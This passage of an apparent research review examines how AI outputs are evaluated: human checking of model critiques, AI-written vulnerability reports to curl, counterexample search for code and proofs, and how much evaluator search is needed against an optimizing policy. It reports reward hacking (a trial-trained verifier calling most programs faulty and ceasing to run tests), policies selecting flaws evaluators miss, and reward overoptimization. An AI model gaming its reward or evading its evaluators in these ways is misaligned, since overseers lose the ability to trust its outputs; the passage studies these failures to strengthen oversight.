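The second level beat the vote by an average of 1.6 percentage points, or one question in 64. Most of its advantage over a single critique could therefore come from the additional work rather than from critiquing critiques. On the two tests that went to a third level, that level beat a vote among second-level critiques by somewhat more, 4.2 points for English reading and 2.6 for mathematics.

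A second experiment comes closer to the situation that worries safety researchers. Participants judged answers and critiques from Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, on harder mathematics and English tests where the models did better than participants working alone.

| Test and model | Participants alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
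| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Reading the model's answers helped a lot. Reading its critiques helped further in three of the four settings, but adding another level of critique lowered accuracy in three of the four. If these tests also had 64 questions, the drops amount to one to three questions and could be due to chance. Participants usually did better than the model they were judging, but by at most 8.6 points, and they did worse in two of the twelve comparisons. The results support one level of checking critiques more than a long chain.

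In a third experiment, models critiqued their own work and gained little. When Qwen2.5-14B saw one correct and one wrong input, it reached the right answer 55.5% of the time at the first level, 55.7% at the second and 52.3% at the third. Gemma 2 9B improved from 42.3% to 51.1%. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen recovered the right answer in less than 2% of cases at every level. Another level cannot help much if the judge mainly follows what it reads. These models are small and old by current standards, and Wen and colleagues suggest that training in critique could improve them. DeepSeekMath-V2 supports that suggestion, but only for a single level of checking, because it settles doubtful cases with more votes rather than a third level.

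Judging a critique can be harder than judging the original work. The programmers in *FindTheFlaws* judged programs more accurately than they judged arguments about those programs. A wrong argument can add a confusing step to a question the reader could have answered directly.

### When a person has to judge the claim

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments removed some of its false claims, but they were reviewing short programs they understood. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people checking a model's claims about unfamiliar subjects. The participants judged answers rather than critiques, but they also had to decide whether a confident claim was true.

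The 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom. Each worked through 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. They first stated how likely each answer was, then saw GPT-4's answer with its reasoning and were told that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After revising their estimate, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without generative AI and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

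The research questions did not help. Participants who had them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants spent roughly 16 hours each on research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so accepting all of its answers would have been slightly more accurate than either group.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Experts later reviewed the research questions that GPT-4 had written for the twelve answers it got wrong. They considered only 39% of the questions likely to lead a layperson toward the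 truth, and 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On its test of factual knowledge, participants who reached the right answer had exchanged an average of 4.5 messages with the model, compared with 5.6 for those who didn't. This fits a strategy of answering when you know and deferring to the model when you don't. The strategy raises accuracy without any real checking, and once the questions are too hard for the person, it means always deferring to the model.

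A person checking critiques starts from the claim that a flaw exists. If the same habit applies, they will accept critiques they cannot disprove, and their mistakes will be false alarms. The labelers in Saunders and colleagues' study mostly avoided this, since the share of valid flaws in their reports hardly fell when they saw model critiques. They could compare each critique with a text in front of them, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants had to find the evidence in an unfamiliar field. This difference suggests that a human validator's reliability depends more on having something to check the claim against than on the time available.

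### Code review comments in daily use

Programmers are well placed to check comments on their own code. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer reads every internal code change and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, developers inside the company changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. The system also reviews more than 100,000 outside code changes a day.

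These figures do not measure precision directly. An author may ignore a correct but minor comment, or change code that was fine because that is quicker than arguing. The figures also come from a system that developers tuned to leave out doubtful comments. Trębacz and colleagues say that asking GPT-5 for every possible issue in a change produces many more true findings but much lower precision, while asking only for serious bugs produces fewer true findings and higher precision. OpenAI therefore limits the work for its human validators partly by searching less widely.

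### Vulnerability reports and the people who check them

Open-source projects can't adjust the search in this way, because anyone can run a model over their code and send in what it finds. The best public record comes from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data that has perhaps thirty billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the security reports the project receives.

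*Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) says that in July 2025, each security report to curl occupied three or four members of its seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours apiece, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. About 20% of that year's reports were obvious low-quality AI text, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team spent 30 to 240 hours reading reports for each vulnerability it confirmed.

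Stenberg tried several filters, according to an account of one of his talks by LWN, a news site for Linux developers. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. He screened senders because checking their claims took the most work. Confident claims added to that work. In the post that announced the end of curl's payments for reports, excerpted in LWN's *Stenberg*, he complained that people twisted minor findings into critical ones and argued for them at length.

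The payments ended early in 2026. When curl returned to the reporting site HackerOne in March, low-quality AI reports were no longer a problem, although most reports still did not describe a vulnerability. Stenberg, posting as bagder, said this was because the tools had changed, not because of anything the project did. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities by April, slightly above the level before AI-written reports became common. A much larger share than before described real bugs that were not security problems, and almost every report involved AI.

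The workload grew even though precision had tripled. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his working days on them. At seven reports a week, about six are not vulnerabilities, so the team had three times as many to turn down as in the first half of 2025, when it received two reports a week. Better reports can also take longer to handle, because they are long and detailed and each confirmed vulnerability requires a patch, a search for the version that introduced it, and a public advisory.

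Other projects have had the same experience. In a comment reproduced in Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on the Linux kernel's security list, said the list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and the kernel team had to bring in more maintainers. Different people using similar tools also began to report the same bug, and these duplicates take time to recognize but add no new information.

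#### Real flaws that do not matter enough

In November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source code sent curl's maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers initially confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They judged that three were not bugs and that one was completely wrong, because its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability described in the claim.

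Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described the kind of problem claimed, partly because the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Many of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever encountered them. A validator that checked only whether each flaw existed would have passed nearly all of these reports and saved the maintainers very little work. At the time of writing, the maintainers had not fixed eleven of the bugs.

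Anthropic reports a smaller gap for Project Glasswing, in which it uses its Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software. The model found 23,019 candidates in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of these.

| Reports | Amount | What the checkers confirmed |
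|---|---|---|
| To curl, first half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% were vulnerabilities |
| To curl, spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% were vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic's scan of curl, November 2026 | 45 | 11% were vulnerabilities and 80% were ordinary bugs |
| Project Glasswing, rated high or critical | 1,752 | 90.6% were valid and 62.4% were high or critical |

The rows are not directly comparable. The curl scan consisted almost entirely of findings that Anthropic's analysis had rated low-severity, whereas the Glasswing sample contains only findings that the model rated as serious. Curl's maintainers also decide for themselves what counts as a vulnerability, while Anthropic published the totals for its own project. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company withholds the details outsiders would need to check the figures.

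In Glasswing, paid experts check the findings before maintainers see them, which protects the maintainers but moves the queue to the experts. Five months into the project, only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to VulnCheck, a security company. It quotes Anthropic as saying that human review is the bottleneck. The model's precision was already high, so removing the remaining false findings would shorten the queue by less than a tenth, if the assessed sample is typical. Ranking the true findings by importance, or confirming them automatically, would save more time.

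Curl's maintainers eventually stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, and *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026) contains their account of the month. They felt relief within days, caught up on other work, and saw almost no drawbacks, although they could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. In the autumn, they received a report of a flaw that they rated high in severity, a rating they had given only twice since 2021. They brought the next release forward by a few weeks. If that report had arrived in July, nobody would have worked on it until August.

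## Searching for counterexamples that can be run or checked

People validate critiques slowly, as curl's maintainers found. A critic can spare them much of this work by submitting an input that makes a program fail, because a computer can run the input and compare the output with the right answer. This check lets through almost no false critiques, so precision stays near 100% however wide the search. If a critic proposes a thousand inputs and 999 do nothing, the evaluator wastes only computation on them. The remaining difficulty is finding an input that makes the program fail.

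A proposed counterexample that hasn't been checked can be as unreliable as any other critique. *Honesty Is a Race* tested a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on short programs. Before further training, the model wrongly called 29% of the correct programs faulty, and only 61% of the counterexamples it proposed were valid. Running the proposed inputs removes both kinds of mistake, because no valid input can make a correct program fail.

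### What a computer needs to confirm a counterexample

Suppose a shop has plenty of coins worth 1, 3 and 4, and the task is to find the smallest number of coins that pays a given amount. A policy submits this program:

```python
def fewest_coins(amount):
    count = 0
    for coin in [4, 3, 1]:
        count += amount // coin
        amount %= coin
    return count
```

The program uses a greedy method, always taking the largest coin that still fits. It finds the fewest coins for every amount from 1 to 5. For 6, it uses three coins (4, 1 and 1) when two 3s are enough, so 6 is a counterexample to the claim that the program is correct.

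To confirm this, a computer must know which amounts the task allows and what the right answer is. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, write the claim that a program is correct as

H(x) ⇒ P(x)

where H(x) means that the input x meets the task's conditions and P(x) means that the program handles x correctly. A counterexample is an input for which H is true and P is false. One script checks the conditions, and another compares the program's output with that of a trusted solution.

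Both parts depend on the wording of the task. If the shop had only one coin of each kind, nobody could pay exactly 6, so 6 might not be a valid input. If the task asked for any coins that add up to the amount, a 4 and two 1s would be a correct answer.

The checking scripts can also contain bugs. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had a model attack these scripts before it attacked any contest program. The model looked for forbidden inputs and wrong outputs that the scripts accepted, and for unusual but correct ones that they rejected. People had to repair the scripts in under 5% of cases, mainly for hard problems where checking an input or output is itself a difficult computation. Expert programmers then inspected 600 of the resulting counterexamples and found them all valid, so the true error rate is probably below 0.5%.

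On 1,000 problems that need a custom script to judge the output, adding these counterexamples to the existing tests raised the share of wrong programs rejected from 84.0% to 96.1%. The share of supposedly correct programs rejected rose only from 3.4% to 3.6%, and Shi and colleagues argue that such rejections expose real bugs that earlier tests missed. The improvement in catching wrong programs may be smaller on new programs, because the model generated its inputs to break wrong programs from the same collection.

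### REFUTE and the difficulty of finding one

In February 2025, finding a counterexample still seemed very hard for language models. Sinha and colleagues built a benchmark called REFUTE from 324 wrong programs submitted to contests on the website Codeforces. The model reads the task and the wrong program, then writes a program that prints a test input, so it can produce a large or intricate input without writing it out in full. The input counts as a counterexample if it meets the task's constraints and the wrong program's output differs from the official solution's.

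| Model | Problems it could solve, estimated from its rating | Programs broken, given only the task and the wrong program | Programs broken, also shown the correct solution | Programs broken, able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% | 8.6% |

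OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, found counterexamples for about 9% of the programs, although its contest rating implied that it could solve nearly half of the problems. Showing it the correct solution barely helped. Even with that solution, a model still has to find an input on which the two programs behave differently. Letting models run code greatly reduced the number of invalid inputs, but only DeepSeek-R1 found counterexamples for more programs this way, and its gain was modest. It reached 8.6% in a version without worked examples.

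Sinha and colleagues concluded that verification can be harder for models than solving the problem. Much of the case for evaluator search assumes that verification is easier. But the comparison is uneven, because they estimated the solve rates from ratings instead of measuring them and deliberately chose wrong programs that were hard to break.

The researchers began with 647 problems and removed those that needed a special grading program or had a low difficulty rating, which left 403. For each remaining problem, they chose one wrong program, giving priority first to those that had passed all the official tests before another contestant broke them, and then to those that had passed many tests. A model then wrote a generator of random inputs for each problem without seeing the wrong program. The researchers removed the 58 programs that these inputs broke within a minute, as well as 21 that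 contained a deliberate trap, a failure that occurs only for one unlikely value.

The filtering makes the benchmark a good test of reasoning about code, but it also lowers the success rate relative to the solve rate. The researchers discarded wrong programs that were easy to break but kept every suitable problem above a modest difficulty rating, even if a model could solve it easily. If the 58 discarded programs were restored and counted as broken, o3-mini's best result would rise from 9.3% to about 23%. That is still less than half of its estimated solve rate, so the random-input filter explains only part of the gap.

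The preference for subtly wrong programs may explain some of the rest. On programs that had passed all the official tests, the two best models succeeded only about 4% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, however, the number of tests a program had passed did not predict whether a model could break it. Neither did the problem's difficulty or the programmer's skill.

### When nobody has a trusted answer

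REFUTE had an official solution for every problem. An evaluator that judges new work often has none, because people who already have a correct program have less need for the policy to write one. Sinha and colleagues tested a substitute, in which the model writes a slow, simple solution and a generator of small random inputs. For the coin task, the slow solution could try every combination of coins. A computer then runs the slow solution and the program being judged on the random inputs until their outputs differ.

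On average, 35% of the attempts ended with a false counterexample. In 86% of these, the model's slow solution was wrong, and in the rest the input broke the task's rules. With this method, o3-mini found real counterexamples to 8.3% of the programs, but its slow solution was at fault in another 32% of attempts, so at most about one in five of its reported counterexamples was real. Every program in REFUTE is wrong, so a false counterexample there still leads to the right verdict, but it would be a false alarm if the policy's program were correct.

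Access to the official solution raised this kind of search's success rate from 4.0% to 15.1% for DeepSeek-V3, the highest for any method in the study, and from 4.0% to 9.9% for DeepSeek-R1. The official solution removed errors in the reference answer and was fast enough to run on large inputs, where some bugs first appear. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded more often when it combined random search with a trusted answer than when it saw the correct solution and reasoned about it.

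Another substitute is to compare several candidate programs. *AdverMCTS* (2026) rewards an attacking model for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs. But as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict*, a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. The comparison also misses the errors that a policy makes most consistently, because candidates that share a mistake agree with one another.

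Some counterexamples can be checked without a trusted solution. For example, anyone can see that two 3s make 6 and that two coins are fewer than three. When people can check a better answer directly, an evaluator can ask the critic to supply one along with the input. This doesn't help when the task itself is unclear, as it was for most of the defective programs that every auditor in Dong's study missed.

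### How often newer models succeed

By 2026, models had become much better at finding inputs that break programs. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced UOJ-Bench, which contains real submissions to a programming website. They include 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Deng and colleagues gave models one attempt at each of these programs, without the ability to run code. GPT-5.5 broke 77.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67.1%.

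On the most similar programs in REFUTE, the best models of early 2025 succeeded about 4% of the time. The two sets contain different programs, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly, but a difference this large probably reflects real progress. REFUTE's low success rates no longer describe strong models. It is less clear whether breaking a program is still harder than writing a correct one, because that comparison needs measured solve rates on the same problems.

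UOJ-Bench contains only faulty programs, so a model that called everything faulty would get a perfect verdict score. Deng and colleagues therefore built USACO-Judge, with 900 programs written by people and models for problems from 2026 contests. A third of the programs are correct. On the harder problems, the results show what an evaluator gains by requiring a working counterexample:

| Model | Faulty programs it called faulty | Correct programs it called faulty | Faulty programs it broke with a confirmed input |
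|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 20% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 32% | 88% |
| Arbiter | 92% | 33% | 79% |

The middle column is calculated from the share of correct programs that each model accepted. An evaluator that rejected every program GPT-5.5 called faulty would catch 96% of the faulty programs but also reject a fifth of the correct ones. If one program in ten were faulty, about 35% of those rejections would be justified. In this test, requiring a confirmed counterexample for each rejection lowers the share of faulty programs caught to 92% and removes the false alarms, provided that the checking scripts and the official solution are right.

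On UOJ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved about a quarter of the hard programs and so proposed no input to break them. When it did try, it broke the program 89% of the time. An evaluator could require the model to propose an input for every program, much as constrained decoding made CriticGPT comment on more of the code. Critics that must object usually raise more false alarms, but here running the inputs would filter them out. The model would probably break fewer than 89% of the programs it had wrongly approved, because those programs are likely to be harder to break.

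#### More attempts and better training

Deng and colleagues trained Arbiter, the third model in the table, to break programs. It has 35 billion parameters and can run its own tests, but it has no access to the official tests or a correct solution. Before this training, the model broke 16.1% of the faulty programs across UOJ-Bench and USACO-Judge without tools, and 40.6% when it could run code. Training raised this to 62.7%.

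The training reward had to depend on evidence. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues based the reward only on whether the model's verdict was correct. Because 85% of the training programs were faulty, the model could earn a good reward by usually calling programs faulty. Its reward rose, but its accuracy on separate problems stayed between 56% and 58%, and it almost stopped running tests. In the final version, a correct rejection earned at most 1 point, of which 0.75 required an input that broke the program.

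No comparable evidence exists for an approval, so the model could still earn the full reward by guessing that a program was correct. Deng and colleagues tried an extra penalty for wrong approvals. On the harder problems in USACO-Judge, the penalty raised the share of approved programs that were correct from 78% to 81%, but it lowered the share of correct programs that the model approved from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final model.

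Deng and colleagues sampled eight attempts per program from the original model, the version with tools and the trained version, and all three broke more programs with more attempts. However, a single attempt by Arbiter succeeded more often than eight attempts by the original model without tools.

Shi and colleagues had models try to break programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the official tests. The models could revise a failed attack up to five times. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs when it reasoned before answering and 23.8% when it didn't. GPT-5-mini broke 51.4% with revision and 46.6% without it. In these experiments, reasoning and training increased success more than additional attempts did, though none of the comparisons held computation equal.

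### Random tests and tests aimed at a suspected flaw

The greedy coin program fails for 6, 10, 14 and every fourth amount after that. Ten amounts drawn at random from a large range would expose the flaw about 94% of the time, so finding it doesn't take a clever critic. If a program failed on only one input in a million, a thousand random tests would miss the flaw 99.9% of the time. The deliberate traps that Sinha and colleagues removed from REFUTE also fail on very few inputs. Random tests would almost never trigger them, but they are obvious to anyone who reads the code.

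A tester can therefore gain a lot from seeing the program. Some systems write tests from the task description alone. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) instead trains a model to read the program and write tests that target its likely bugs. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) likewise rewards a test when a particular wrong program fails it and the correct solution passes it.

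Some types of failure are also harder to trigger than others. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 52.2% on programs that give wrong answers but only 21.2% on programs that run too slowly. Exposing a slow program often takes a very large input with the right structure. Arbiter handles this by writing a program that generates the input, and between 7% and 24% of its valid inputs were at least a megabyte.

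Deng and colleagues provide a rough comparison of the approaches. For each problem, Qwen3-30B wrote 64 programs, and a selection method chose one. The figures are the shares of problems for which the chosen program was correct:

| Selection method | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary choice | 66.2% | 28.9% |
| Randomly generated inputs | 70.4% | 34.1% |
| Tests written by a model (CodeT) | 70.5% | 32.1% |
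| Earlier verifier that can use tools | 73.7% | 34.9% |
| Arbiter, one call per program | 82.6% | 43.6% |
| Perfect choice | 86.3% | 50.0% |

Model-written tests did no better overall than random inputs, while Arbiter came much closer to a perfect choice. The comparison is weaker evidence for aimed tests than it appears, because the three middle methods' results come from earlier publications that used other samples of programs, and the methods used different amounts of computation. Arbiter also used its verdicts to choose programs, so its advantage comes from judging correct programs better as well as from finding better counterexamples.

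The two approaches also seem able to find many of the same flaws. When Shi and colleagues removed random and extreme inputs from their system, its success rate fell only from 51.4% to 50.1%. Removing the component that analyzes the target program lowered it to 49.9%. An evaluator can therefore start with random tests, which take little compute, and save the targeted search for programs that pass them.

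A few flaws need a specialized attack. Some contest programs compare long texts by hashing, which means computing a short number from each text and comparing the numbers. Two different texts can produce the same number, but with a good hash this almost never happens by chance. Shi and colleagues added a mathematical method that constructs such pairs. It broke every program vulnerable to it, which was only about 0.4% of the total.

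### Disproving mathematical statements

Counterexamples can also disprove mathematical claims. The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0 holds for n from 0 to 39 but fails at 40, where the value is 41 × 41. In a formal disproof, a model writes the claim in a language such as Lean, gives a counterexample and proves that it violates the claim. Lean then checks the proof. The formal statement is the specification, so the evaluator needs no reference answer.

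*Learning to Disprove* (2026) trains models to find counterexamples to false statements made by altering true theorems. For example, "if a < b and c > 0, then ac < bc" becomes false without the condition c > 0, and c = 0 gives a counterexample. The training set has roughly 575,000 of these statements, according to *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). That paper instead checks counterexamples with a short Python program for each theorem, which takes tens of milliseconds, compared with seconds in Lean.

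*Learning to Disprove* tested models on 1,058 formal problems from textbooks of counterexamples, allowing one, four or nine attempts per problem. The specially trained model solved substantially more problems than the existing models.

A formal disproof refutes only the formal statement, which may differ from what the policy claimed. Suppose the policy claims that n² ≥ 1 for every positive whole number n. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a translation that omits "positive" has the counterexample n = 0, although the original claim is true. *Learning to Disprove* reports the number of textbook problems solved instead of a success rate because automatic translation introduced inaccuracies into the problems.

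*FaithformBench* (2026) measures such mistranslations. It takes reasoning steps that people marked as valid and alters them so that most become invalid. A model translates the altered steps, and an automatic prover tries to prove the translations. If the prover succeeds on an invalid step, the translation has lost the error. An evaluator that relies on formal disproofs needs this kind of check because Lean cannot detect that a statement was mistranslated.

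### Flaws that no counterexample can show

A working counterexample proves that a program fails but doesn't explain why. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, Arbiter produced a working counterexample for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore a good sign that the diagnosis is right, but an evaluator that required one would discard more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses.

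Diagnoses were also more useful for repair than programs that generate counterexamples. When GPT-OSS-120B revised programs for the hardest contest problems, it averaged 32.8 out of 100 with Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis, and 26.3 with the verdict and a counterexample generator. Adding the generator to the diagnosis did not consistently help.

Many claims can't be tested by running code on an input. A summary can mislead by leaving out the main finding, even if every sentence in it is true. An evaluator can point to the omission, but someone must judge whether it matters. Claims about what usually happens are also hard to refute with a single counterexample, since one patient who got worse doesn't disprove that a drug helps most patients. Sinha and colleagues note that many scientific hypotheses are hard to express in a form that code can test.

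Even when a claim has a precise meaning, its counterexample may be practically impossible to find, like the hidden assignment in the 3-SAT puzzle.

A proof can also be defective when its theorem is true. If one of its steps is false, a critic may still find a counterexample to that step, such as the set containing 2 and −3 for the IMO solution that misused an earlier result. But a step may be true and lack a justification. One solution in *Hard2Verify* proved an equation for a single input and then claimed that it held in general. If it does hold in general, searching for counterexamples will not expose the gap. To catch such a gap mechanically, the evaluator has to require a formal proof, which Lean will reject until someone supplies the missing argument.

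## How much evaluator search it takes to match a policy's search

Even an evaluator that can confirm every counterexample has to decide how long to look for one before it accepts an answer. It could try to match the policy's search in any of four ways. It could run one check for each attempt the policy made (equal samples), or use as much computation as the policy did (equal computation). It could search until it catches flaws in the submitted answers as often as it would in unselected ones (equal hit rate). Or it could try to keep up as the policy adapts to its verdicts over many rounds of training (equal pressure).

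### How selection raises the number of checks

Suppose that all of a policy's attempts at a hard problem are flawed. In 90% of them, each check has a 50% chance of catching the flaw, and in the other 10% the chance is only 2%. The policy runs up to eight independent checks on each attempt, drops the attempt at the first objection, and submits the first one that passes all eight. The share of submitted answers with a hard-to-catch flaw is then

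0.1 × 0.98^8 / (0.1 × 0.98^8 + 0.9 × 0.5^8) ≈ 96%

The policy needs about 11 attempts and 29 checks, on average, to find an answer that passes. If a check takes twice as much computation as an attempt, the policy's whole search costs as much as 34 checks. Suppose the evaluator uses the same kind of check, rejects an answer after any objection, and has a 5% false-alarm rate per check:

| Evaluator's target | Checks of the submitted answer | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers rejected |
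|---|---|---|---|
| Equal samples | 11 | 23% | 43% |
| Equal computation | 34 | 52% | 83% |
| Catching 95% of the hard-to-catch flaws | 149 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Eleven checks would catch 92% of the policy's flawed raw attempts but only 23% of the flawed answers it submits. Running 149 checks would restore a high catch rate, but only about one in 2,000 sound answers would pass. To reject at most 5% of sound answers with that many checks, the evaluator would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,900 per check. A better critic would help more than a larger search. Raising each check's chance of catching a hard flaw from 2% to 10% would let 29 checks catch 95% of such flaws, but without a validator they would still reject 77% of sound answers.

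Counting samples also ignores the search done during training. A policy that has learned to write only hard-to-catch flaws can submit its first attempt. An evaluator that matches the policy's sample count then runs only one check, which catches the flaw 2% of the time.

### What happens when a policy optimizes against an evaluator

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favor answers that an evaluator scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this can go before it makes answers worse, which they call overoptimization. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, and trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. As they optimized harder against a smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising.

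They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones. For best-of-N it is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

with the natural logarithm. This gives about 1.2 for N = 8, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000, so the distance grows slowly even when the search grows enormously. The gold score followed the curve

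gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that value, which means four times the divergence. If the peak came at N = 64, the entire gain would disappear only at about N = 890,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

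Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. A larger policy did not overoptimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N did for a similar gain, so divergence can't be used to compare optimization pressure across methods.

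If the evaluator's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score would waste some effort but never lower the true quality. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, half of any increase in the score is real. Averaging eight independent checks reduces the variance of the noise to an eighth and raises the real share to 8/9, or 89%. More checks can therefore offset random errors, but not errors the checks share. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, so either the noise had some other form or the reward model systematically favored certain bad answers.

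*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) connects the limit to the amount of human feedback. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, performance grew roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once K exceeds log M, more optimization brings no further gain. Because K is close to log N − 1 for best-of-N, the law implies, if its unknown constants are ignored, that a search ten times as large needs about ten times as many comparisons to support it.

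Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons.

None of these three studies gave the evaluator more computation per answer. Plesner and colleagues used two AI judges, and training against the smaller one produced the same rise and fall, but the judges differed in size, not in how many checks they ran. The laws for reward models therefore show why a fixed evaluator eventually fails, but not how far extra search would move the point of failure.

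### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

A developer who controls both sides can measure how to divide a budget between them. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each solution 50 times, or 10,000 checks per problem. It then compared the top candidates directly if their scores were close. The table gives the number of problems solved:

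| Test | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Highest-rated of 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 contest problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

The results come from a single run, but checking beat voting on every test. The largest gains came from increasing both solutions and checks. More solutions also made selection more accurate on problems where at least one solution was correct, even with the number of checks per solution fixed. The researchers explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify. This is evidence that a wider search by the policy need not overwhelm the checker.

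One AIME problem shows the benefit and the danger of choosing the solution with the highest score. Only one of the 200 solutions gave the correct answer, 601, and it scored 98% on the checks. The most common answer, 1, appeared 124 times and scored 36%, but another wrong answer, 6, scored 76%. Without the one correct solution, the system would have chosen 6. When the policy cannot solve a problem, extra attempts can only lead the system to a wrong answer with a higher score.

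The 10,000 checks are also expensive. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared checking with majority voting at equal computation. If a solution costs one unit and a check costs λ units, then S solutions with V checks each cost

S × (1 + λV)

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated solutions to 128 mathematics problems, and a version of the model trained as a verifier checked them. A check could be twice as long as a solution (λ = 2), so a solution with 32 checks took 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one.

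Checking matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but counting the checks as well, it needed eight times as much computation. Beating voting's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so checking was worthwhile only with a large computing budget. Checking helped most on the hardest problems, where the relative gain over voting reached 30%. The trained checker also needed far less computation than the same model without that training, which again suggests improving the checks rather than adding more of them.

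Singhi and colleagues found that as the budget grows, the best number of solutions grows 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the best number of checks per solution. A budget a hundred times larger therefore calls for roughly 16 to 22 times as many solutions and five or six times as many checks per solution. The total number of checks is the product of the two, so it still grows about a hundredfold. DeepSeekMath-V2 also spends much of its search on verification, with 64 checks per proof.

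These results don't settle how much an independent evaluator should search. Voting works only when solutions end in short answers that a program can compare, but an evaluator often receives a single program or proof. The two studies also used the checks to choose an answer, whereas an evaluator has to judge one already chosen. Both studies tested models that are weak by current standards.

### When the policy is more capable than its evaluator

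Extra search may also have to make up for a difference in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one model oversees another that tries to defeat oversight. They rated both sides with Elo scores, a system from chess that turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning:

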